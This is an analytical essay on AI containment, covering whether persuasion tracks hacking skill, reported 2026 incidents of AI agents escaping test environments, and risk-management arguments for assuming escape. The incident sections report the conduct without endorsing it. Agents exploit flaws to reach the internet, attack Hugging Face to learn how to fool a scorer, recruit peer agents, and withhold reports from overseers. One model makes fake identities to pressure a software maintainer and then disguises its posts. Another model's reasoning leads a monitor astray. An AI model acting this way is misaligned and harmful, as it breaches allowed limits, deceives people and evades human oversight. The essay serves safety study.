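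The benefit of more computing power was much less clear among models that AI companies had refined themselves. After training a model on an enormous amount of text, developers use further training, called post-training, to shape how it responds, and companies do this in different ways. Among these companies' models, the estimated gain from ten times as much computing power was only 0.32 points, which could easily be chance. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training were 3.5 points apart, more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

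Post-training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

The most successful kind of persuasion training also worked on a small model. The researchers had the model write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second AI, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

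Persuasion improved here, but hacking ability did not. The procedure only chooses among replies the small model already writes and doesn't change the model, so it can't have made the model better at finding flaws in software.

Two other studies also trained small models to persuade, though each is weaker evidence. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments and tested it on 835 people. After this training, its texts changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than its earlier texts had, while GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones. But the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy theories to stop it refusing, so the earlier stage was an unusual baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant benefit from a similar kind of training.

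In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained a model with only 3 billion parameters by trial and error, rewarding it when it changed a listener's position. The model became about as persuasive as much larger ones. However, the listeners were other AI models, so the method may not work on people.

#### Two explanations for a high score

If people can train persuasion separately, a model with a high persuasion score may be good at most things, including hacking, or someone may have trained it specifically to persuade. Suppose 80% of the generally capable persuaders can hack their way out of a certain containment system, but only 10% of the specially trained ones can. If the two kinds are equally common, a persuader chosen at random has a 45% chance of being able to hack its way out, rather than 80%.

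A weak link between persuasion and hacking ability is less comforting for the models a laboratory is most likely to want to contain. A laboratory would have little reason to go to great lengths to contain a small model that is good only at political argument. A leading model's persuasive skill may be weak evidence of its hacking ability, but its developers would have other reasons to expect it to hack well, such as its coding scores.

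### Rankings that change with the test

Among leading models, the most generally capable is not always the most persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total, testing four models in each. In the second, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased the share of people taking its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

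Grok 4 was also the least persuasive model overall in the first experiment. Yet when xAI released it in July 2025, it scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. That was about double the score of a leading OpenAI model released three months earlier. Grok 4's knowledge evidently didn't make it correspondingly persuasive.

The models' ranking depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 had the largest effect of the four (20.4 points) when simply asked to persuade, but the smallest (11.0) when told to rely on information. These estimates are imprecise, but they are a reason to be careful about calling any model the most persuasive.

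The choice of test matters even more. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. In most of the tests, another AI played the person to be persuaded. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results, the average rank correlation between tests was only 0.25. The smallest models mostly ranked as poor persuaders across the tests, but among the five most capable models, the average correlation was 0.00.

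In the tests of honest persuasion, models with greater general capability tended to be more persuasive, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.90. Results from tests of manipulation were much less consistent. In one, the model played a con artist asking for donations, and its success was almost unrelated to capability (−0.04). In another, it had to convince a listener of a false claim, and more capable models tended to do worse (−0.57).

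These models did worse at manipulation largely because they were less willing to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, one of which it refused to play.

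*CogManip* (2026), a test of how manipulatively models behave in conversation, found that high scores mostly went to the models that ranked highest in general, though GPT-5.4 was an exception. Instructions can also change how a single model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues explicitly told their model to manipulate people, 30.3% of its responses about public policy contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8% without that instruction.

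A low manipulation score is poor evidence that a contained AI couldn't manipulate its gatekeeper. The AI may have just refused when researchers asked it to manipulate people, and it might not refuse if it wanted to escape.

### How good models have become at hacking

Hacking scores have risen quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In its test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of task AI models can complete at that success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

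Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. It also carried out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending these networks, and the models started with access to them, so the results don't show how the models would perform against well-guarded containment.

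Anthropic later wrote in a system card, a document describing safety tests, that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models it had released. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, open models that anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Persuasion has improved over the same few years. In an earlier study that Chen and colleagues cite, an older Claude model was about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In their own first experiment, newer models increased support for an immigration policy by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. So newer models tend to be better at both skills, and if we know only that an AI is highly persuasive, we can reasonably guess that it is recent and therefore a fairly good hacker. But this doesn't show that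 the best persuader among models of the same age is also the best hacker.

### The same models tested on both

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ten models on hacking and persuasion. In the hacking test, the models attacked computers with known flaws, some of them protected by firewalls or hidden among computers without flaws. In the persuasion tests, the models tried to reverse other AI models' opinions and manipulate their votes. The table gives each model's rank, with its score in brackets.

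| Model | Hacking (score out of 1) | Changing opinions (average shift) | Manipulating votes (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 (0.335) | 2 (4.87) | 7 (77.4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 (0.280) | 10 (2.69) | 10 (65.3%) |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 (0.190) | 9 (3.25) | 4 (87.5%) |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 4 (0.170) | 6 (3.64) | 1 (94.4%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 (0.166) | 4 (3.97) | 5 (83.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6 (0.161) | 1 (5.21) | 2 (92.7%) |
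| MiniMax-M2.1 | 7 (0.153) | 8 (3.37) | 9 (68.0%) |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 8 (0.075) | 3 (4.37) | 3 (91.7%) |
| Kimi K2 | 9 (0.063) | 5 (3.96) | 8 (71.4%) |
| Grok 4 | 10 (0.012) | 7 (3.62) | 6 (79.2%) |

The rank correlation between hacking and changing opinions is −0.10, and between hacking and manipulating votes it is −0.04. Taken at face value, a model's persuasiveness tells us nothing about its hacking. (The researchers' text and their table disagree about whether any model got past a firewall, but the hacking ranks are the same either way.)

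Ten models are too few to establish whether persuasion and hacking ability rise together. The 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.6. A single model can also change the result. GPT-5.2 came second at hacking and last in both persuasion tests, and without it the correlations would be 0.10 and 0.27. If it did badly because it was reluctant to manipulate, as GPT-5.6 Sol was with false claims, its scores understate how well it could persuade.

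The results also don't rule out a moderate link through general capability. If hacking correlates with capability at 0.8, the simple common-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.40 to 0.72 between hacking and the honest-persuasion tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran. The lower part of that range is within the confidence interval. Liu and colleagues also report that, in their earlier experiments, models with greater general capability did better both at changing people's opinions and at a simpler set of hacking challenges.

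Persuasion may relate to hacking ability differently when models persuade people rather than other AI models. In the average effects that Chen and colleagues measured in November 2025, Claude ranked first, followed by GPT, Gemini and Grok. The four models rank in the same order on the hacking test, a match that would occur one time in 24 if the two rankings were unrelated.

This match is only weak evidence that persuasion and hacking ability rise together. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5, but the hacking score is for the later GPT-5.2. The match also disappears if we count only the conversations in which the researchers simply asked the models to persuade, because GPT-5 then ranks above Claude.

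### Separate risks in safety frameworks

Liu and colleagues, mostly at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treat cyber offence as one category of risk and persuasion and manipulation as another. Similarly, a 2025 UK government factsheet lists cyber security and human influence as separate areas of AISI's testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models commit to assessing, and Google DeepMind has added manipulation to the capabilities it evaluates before releasing a model. OpenAI once rated GPT-4o's persuasive abilities a "medium" risk.

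Separate categories for persuasion and hacking make sense whether or not the abilities are related, because a propaganda campaign and an attack on a power company do different kinds of harm and call for different defences. Separate categories also help with containment, since a laboratory that tests both abilities doesn't have to guess one from the other. But an AI might fall just short of a developer's limit for each ability and still escape by combining the two.

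### From present models to a superintelligence

A superintelligence is by definition good at both persuasion and hacking, so the correlation between them matters only for an AI that has shown it can persuade but whose other abilities are unknown. Such an AI may be far more capable than any model in these comparisons, and the present pattern might not apply to it for several reasons.

Epoch AI describes a "contingent" world, in which the correlations seen today between AI abilities depend on what developers choose to train. If that is our world, a company that wanted the best possible salesman or negotiator might push persuasion far ahead of other abilities. An AI that improved itself might start with whatever skills helped it most, which could produce a pattern quite unlike the one customer demand has produced so far.

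There may also be hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded, according to theories that Hackenburg and colleagues mention. If so, very capable AIs might all persuade about equally well but still differ greatly at hacking. The correlation between the two skills among these AIs would then be close to zero, even if every one of them could both persuade its gatekeeper and break out of containment.

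The weak correlations might also understate how closely persuasion is tied to general capability. Some capable models get low manipulation scores because their developers have trained them to refuse. An AI determined to escape would use whatever ability it had, so its skill at persuasion might be a better guide to its skill at hacking than the tests on present models suggest.

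## Recorded cases of AI systems leaving their test environments

During 2026, AI models got out of several environments where developers were training or testing them. None of the models was superintelligent. These cases are evidence about whether an AI can escape, mainly by technical means, but they don't settle what designers should assume.

Developers call such an environment a sandbox. It is usually less restrictive than the boxes Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined, because the AI needs software and other tools to do its work, and each of these is a possible way out.

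### An escape on request

In April, Anthropic reported that one of its models had escaped from the secured computer it was working on. According to the company's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a simulated user had told an early version of the model to try to get out and find a way to message the researcher running the test.

Futurism reports that an AI model under test devised a "moderately sophisticated" exploit and used it to reach the internet through a system meant to connect to only a few chosen services. A researcher found out when an unexpected email arrived from the model. The model had exploited a flaw and hadn't needed to persuade anyone.

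The user had asked the model to escape, so the case is evidence of its capability rather than its inclination. Anthropic still listed it as an incident, under a heading about leaking information, which suggests that the company objected to what the model disclosed in the process.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, though nobody had asked them to. An agent here is one running copy of a model, working through a task with tools. OpenAI was measuring how well two models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it didn't intend to release. Each agent had to break into a piece of software by using one specified flaw, then bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability.

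OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Both barriers failed through a shared service that supplied the agents with software. Agents noticed traces of one another there and began using it as a message board. They also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, where they found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They broke into Hugging Face using these credentials and flaws in its own systems.

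The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

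Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without the attack.

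OpenAI's technical report instead describes the motive as an attempt to find the solutions online. METR thinks this motive mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The attack did limited harm. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a program that another company's customer was running and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected.

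OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from an earlier run of the same test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and let testing resume on 7 July. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the attack three days later. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about agents breaking into its research systems.

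#### Agents recruiting agents

The investigators found no case of the agents persuading a human to help them. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one agent proposed contacting a real person, but complied when another vetoed the idea as "social engineering". Only a handful of the agents considered telling OpenAI what was happening, and none did.

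The agents did persuade each other, though. METR describes "recruiters" that looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own chances but give the others useful information. Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board at the time joined the attack, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

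This is weak evidence about how an AI would fare with a human gatekeeper. About 95% of the agents were copies of the same model, and all of them were trying to pass the same test. A human employee doesn't share the AI's aims or habits of thought. The evidence is more worrying for a laboratory that relies on one copy of a model to monitor another.

### Environments that were already open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

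The tasks again involved finding a flag, this time on a fictional company's network. An outside partner had built all four test environments. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet by mistake. The models therefore did not have to break out of the environments to reach the internet, and they broke into outside organisations mostly with basic methods, such as trying weak passwords.

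| Model | What it did outside | What it did when its targets looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, taking user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
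| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security firm's credentials | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic mentions no attempt by a model to persuade anyone to help, and it says none of the models in the first three incidents copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had detected anything.

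#### A maintainer who refused

The closest case to an attempted escape through people happened in a test at AISI, where agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, they went beyond the network and targeted real people or organisations. This wasn't strictly an escape. AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox.

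In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Changes to such a project need a human maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

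AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien probably meant this test when they wrote that agents in an incident at Anthropic had socially engineered people, although AISI was running the test and Anthropic had only made the model.

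The maintainer's position was much like a gatekeeper's, since the agent needed a person's approval and couldn't get it. But one refusal is little evidence of how often people would refuse. Maintainers of public software also expect strangers to send them bad code, whereas a gatekeeper who has worked with a helpful AI for months may be less suspicious.

### A search task in September

The September case matters because the agent was working on a search task, not taking a hacking test. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) relays OpenAI's account of the incident, which happened on 20 September. OpenAI had routed the traffic of a model in training to a stored copy of the web, so that it could practise searching without touching the real one. The model found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot.

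OpenAI had closed off this environment, unlike the ones in Anthropic's incidents, but left a gap. The agent needed no human help to get through it. OpenAI said it was concerned about the gap itself, not any damage. Its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

OpenAI stopped the training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them that involved tools, until it had checked the fix and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. Earlier, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had halted research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and had then gradually restored them.

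News reports sometimes conflated the September escape with another disclosure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that overstepped their instructions while gathering information from US government websites. For example, they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. These agents did not escape containment, because they were already online.

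### Whether to blame the configuration or the model

Some people think these cases happened because developers set up their sandboxes badly, while others think the models have become dangerous enough to get out of reasonable ones.

Poor configuration explains some of the recorded cases. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it called the first three "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning the set-up was more at fault than the model's dispositions.

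Human error explains much less about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did make mistakes, such as giving many agents the same credentials and restarting the tests too soon. But when one agent tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it, and it then got out through a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about and that no checklist would have included. OpenAI could have prevented this escape by removing the shared service, as it later did, but agents needed that service to get software.

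A gap in containment doesn't by itself explain why a model leaves its test environment and attacks the systems it finds. Anthropic came to the same view in a later assessment, which revised the July interpretation. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing.

The main evidence comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in its original transcript. The researchers edited what the model saw to give clearer signs that it was on the real internet. It became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude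 Mythos 5.1.

The models had the same opportunity to leave the test environment but behaved differently, so opportunity alone can't explain their behavior. The percentages deserve less weight because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

OpenAI offers a third reading, that the events of July were an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. The impossible tasks seem to have mattered. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

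But OpenAI's own report makes the combination look less rare. In May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to break into the shared service because it couldn't open files linked in the task. Another agent, which needed a missing protein file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. A third had to give a social media post a particular time. The site didn't allow this, so the agent took full control of the computer and changed the time that way. None of these tasks was a hacking test. A broken link is enough to make a task impossible, and models will encounter many broken links.

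Training had also encouraged agents to probe systems they weren't meant to touch. They sometimes earned a reward after doing so, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

The record supports both explanations, and they depend on each other. Developers have always made configuration mistakes, but a model that couldn't hack could have done little with them. AISI gives a similar explanation for its own test, saying its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

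### How much persuasion had to do with it

AI systems have already escaped their test environments by technical means, so a laboratory shouldn't wait for signs of extraordinary persuasive power before it worries about escape. The three clearest cases are Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's agents in July and September, and there is no sign that a human helped in any of them.

The cases don't show that persuasive skill caused or predicted an escape. To test whether it predicts one, researchers would have to put models of known persuasiveness in the same sandbox and see which escaped. They can't do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has locked it away, and METR was never able to question it. Mythos 5 hacked computer systems and also tried to manipulate people, which is consistent with one general ability underlying both skills, but this is only one model,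 and its manipulation failed.

Persuasion might matter in a way that the AI-box games didn't anticipate, because an AI used to guard another AI may be open to persuasion too. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors, AI systems that read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the earlier incidents. One kind missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was happening in a simulation. That reasoning wasn't addressed to the monitor, and nothing suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to fool one.

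### Gaps in the public record

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the organisations responsible for them. OpenAI set the dates METR could investigate, agreed with METR on seven questions, and could redact any non-public information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. But METR could not investigate the activity in May or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

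Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong objected to these terms, and one argued that nobody should call the report independent. They also pointed out that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and acknowledges that it couldn't rule out that Sol had misled the investigators.

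There are probably more cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log them systematically. The public is also more likely to hear about an escape if it harmed an outsider, as the July attack did.

Most of the known cases come from hacking tests, in which developers turn off the safeguards that would stop a model from breaking into computer systems and then tell it to do so. Such tests probably produce far more escapes than ordinary use. The September search task and the incidents in May show that escapes and attempted escapes also happen outside these tests, but not how often.

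The available figures don't give a reliable rate either. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may have had no way out of the test environment. At AISI, where there was always a way out, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. Even those nine weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them.

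## Why safety engineers assume escape is possible, and what the assumption costs

The incidents of 2026 show that AIs can get out of some sandboxes, but nobody can say how likely a future AI is to escape from a particular one. Developers still have to decide how much to rely on the sandbox, so they must choose what to assume about escape without knowing whether a superintelligence could really do it.

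### The omnipotence test

Under the strictest standard, Yudkowsky's omnipotence test from Arbital, an AI has a bug if it would cause a disaster once it knew everything and could do anything. An AI can pass by staying harmless or by failing safely, for instance by noticing that something odd has happened and suspending itself. The test applies only to AIs meant to act in the real world.

He compares a failed test to a fault in a rocket. Suppose NASA's engineers found that their code would crash and the engines explode whenever four planets lined up. They would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because a program that can fail this way is handling some more general case wrongly, and the alignment is just the example someone noticed.

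Yudkowsky's objection to relying on guesses about an AI's limits also applies to guesses about how fast it will improve. A plan to have programmers press a pause button when they see a sudden gain in the AI's abilities is safe only if the AI improves slowly enough for people to react. Yudkowsky would instead have the AI pause itself whenever it acquires an ability that nobody has approved. The programmers then don't have to guess how fast it might improve, but they must trust that the pausing works.

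That trust was easier to justify for the kind of AI he had in mind in 2016. He asked why anyone would write a program that wanted to hurt them when they could write a different one. Developers of current models don't write a model's motives line by line. They train the model and then try to find out what it will do, so they may fail the test without knowing it and may not know what to change.

Yudkowsky keeps the box as a second line of defence, and it only has to stop an AI with realistic powers that obeys the laws of physics. Estimating what the AI can do is therefore still worthwhile, as long as nobody's safety depends on the estimate alone.

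The conservative assumption is milder, because it doesn't suppose that the AI can do anything it likes once it is out.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A laboratory can't afford every precaution, so it needs a way to choose. Let *p* be the chance that the AI can escape, *L* the loss to expect if it can, *r* the share of that loss that a precaution would prevent, and *c* what the precaution costs. The precaution is worth taking when

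*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a laboratory is considering spending $50 million to study an AI's motives before putting it to work. The laboratory estimates a 5% chance that the AI could escape, an expected loss of $10 billion if it could, and a 40% reduction in that loss from the study. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.4 × $10 billion, or $200 million, which is four times the cost of the study.

The study breaks even when *p* is 1.25%. An engineer who is 98% sure that the AI can't escape should still support the study, because a 2% chance of escape makes the expected saving $80 million.

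The break-even chance falls as the possible loss grows. With the same cost and the same 40% reduction, it is 12.5% for a loss of $1 billion and about 1 in 8,000 for a loss of $1 trillion. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle of risk management that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

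Price also concludes that if an escape could be catastrophic, a person who says the box will hold should need much stronger evidence than a person who says it might not. Criminal courts similarly put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks because missing a real one is worse.

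The value of *r* matters as much as that of *p* and is easy to overestimate. Stronger technical barriers do nothing against an AI that persuades someone to let it out. Making the AI less inclined to do harm would help however it got out.

### Analyses that might be wrong

A laboratory might try to escape this reasoning by showing that *p* is extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is harder than it looks. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the condition that the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

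P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a security team studies a box and puts the chance of escape at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the team has made a serious mistake, and if it has, the chance of escape is 10%. The overall chance of escape is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, which is about one in a thousand.

Nearly all of the risk of escape comes from the possibility that the team has made a mistake. If the team worked for another year and lowered its own estimate to one in a billion, the true chance would still be about one in a thousand. The team would do better to spend the year looking for mistakes or limiting the damage a mistake could do.

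A 1% chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and most flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, although lives depend on getting them right. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

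The model, meaning the simplified description of the world that the calculation uses, can also be wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their description of the bomb left out a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. OpenAI's staff made the same kind of error when they assumed in a safety case that their AI model couldn't reach the live internet. The underlying theory can be wrong too, for example if a box relies on an encryption problem that turns out to be easy.

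Official estimates of very small risks have been badly wrong before. NASA managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on a space shuttle launch. Price recounts that when the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions, and two ended in disaster.

*Probing the Improbable* was mainly about particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One influential safety argument needed around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far more than the two-in-a-billion annual risk it was meant to establish. The argument did turn out to overlook something. The Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The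 collider ran for five years before anyone spotted this gap.

When researchers filled the gap, however, they still estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. So a flaw in a safety argument shows that such a precise figure was unjustified, but not that the danger is real.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. That figure may well follow from the physics, but it can't be the whole risk, because the chance that the physicists have misunderstood something is vastly greater.

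#### How far the argument goes

If a team's estimate of the risk is already close to zero, allowing for a mistake should raise it. The mistake could be in either direction, but almost every other possible value is higher. For the same reason, a person who is 99.9999% sure that a superintelligence would escape should become less sure after allowing for a mistake in the argument.

The figure of one in a thousand depends on two guesses, and nobody has a good way to check the 10%. If the chance of escape after a mistake is 1% instead, the total falls to about one in ten thousand, which is still a hundred times what the team reported. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own method. Even someone who thought the method was 90% likely to be wrong would have to raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million.

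One reason to use a higher guess for an AI than for a collider is that an AI trying to get out might search for exactly what its keepers had overlooked, and a superintelligence would be very good at searching. Particles don't look for weak points in a safety report, so most mistakes in a collider's report will never matter.

A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. In defending the Large Hadron Collider, physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any which didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and that if black holes could both last and lose their charge, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If a laboratory has two independent arguments that an AI won't escape, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the AI has a 10% chance of escaping when both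 are flawed, the overall chance of escape is about 1 in 100,000.

Good evidence that the AI doesn't want to leave would be a second argument of this kind, because it doesn't depend on the strength of the box. It wouldn't be fully independent, though, because an AI clever enough to hide its hacking skills from the people testing the box might also hide its aims from the people studying its motives.

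### What cryptographers and nuclear engineers assume

Engineers in other fields also plan for failures they don't expect. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Modern cryptographers usually also assume that an attacker can choose messages and see them encrypted. They don't think every attacker can do this, but they assume it because designs leak, it is hard to know what an attacker has found out, and a cipher that stays secure under these conditions will also withstand weaker attacks.

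Cryptographers choose a particular set of powers, assume the attacker has all of them, and state what they are still relying on. They leave out unlimited computing power because an attacker who had it could break almost any cipher by trying every key. When AI weakened an assumption about lattices in November 2026, cryptographers could work out which systems were affected because the designers had said which problems had to be hard.

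Designers of nuclear power plants assume that the largest pipe carrying coolant to the reactor snaps in two, and they have to show that the emergency cooling would prevent a meltdown even if one of the safety components failed at the same time. They also put a strong containment building around the reactor, though a good designer expects never to need the building or the emergency cooling.

Containing a superintelligence is more like designing a cipher than like maintaining a pipe, because both a cipher and a box for AI have to withstand intelligent opponents. Engineers can estimate how often pipes fail by counting past failures. That method is less reliable for an AI, which might behave well during inspections in order to escape later. The comparison with cryptography is imperfect, though, because cryptographers have had decades to attack each other's ciphers, whereas nobody has practiced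 containing a superintelligence.

### What happens when escape is certain

Nuclear engineers use fault trees to trace how smaller failures could combine into an accident. The failures are joined by AND gates, where all of them have to happen, or OR gates, where one is enough. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence.

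In Barrett and Baum's tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions: a superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that can improve itself into one, containment fails, people fail to make the AI's goals safe, the AI doesn't make them safe itself, and nobody can deter it. They use "containment" broadly, to include limits on how fast an AI improves itself. They give no probabilities because they consider most of them too uncertain.

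A smaller tree is enough to see what the conservative assumption does:

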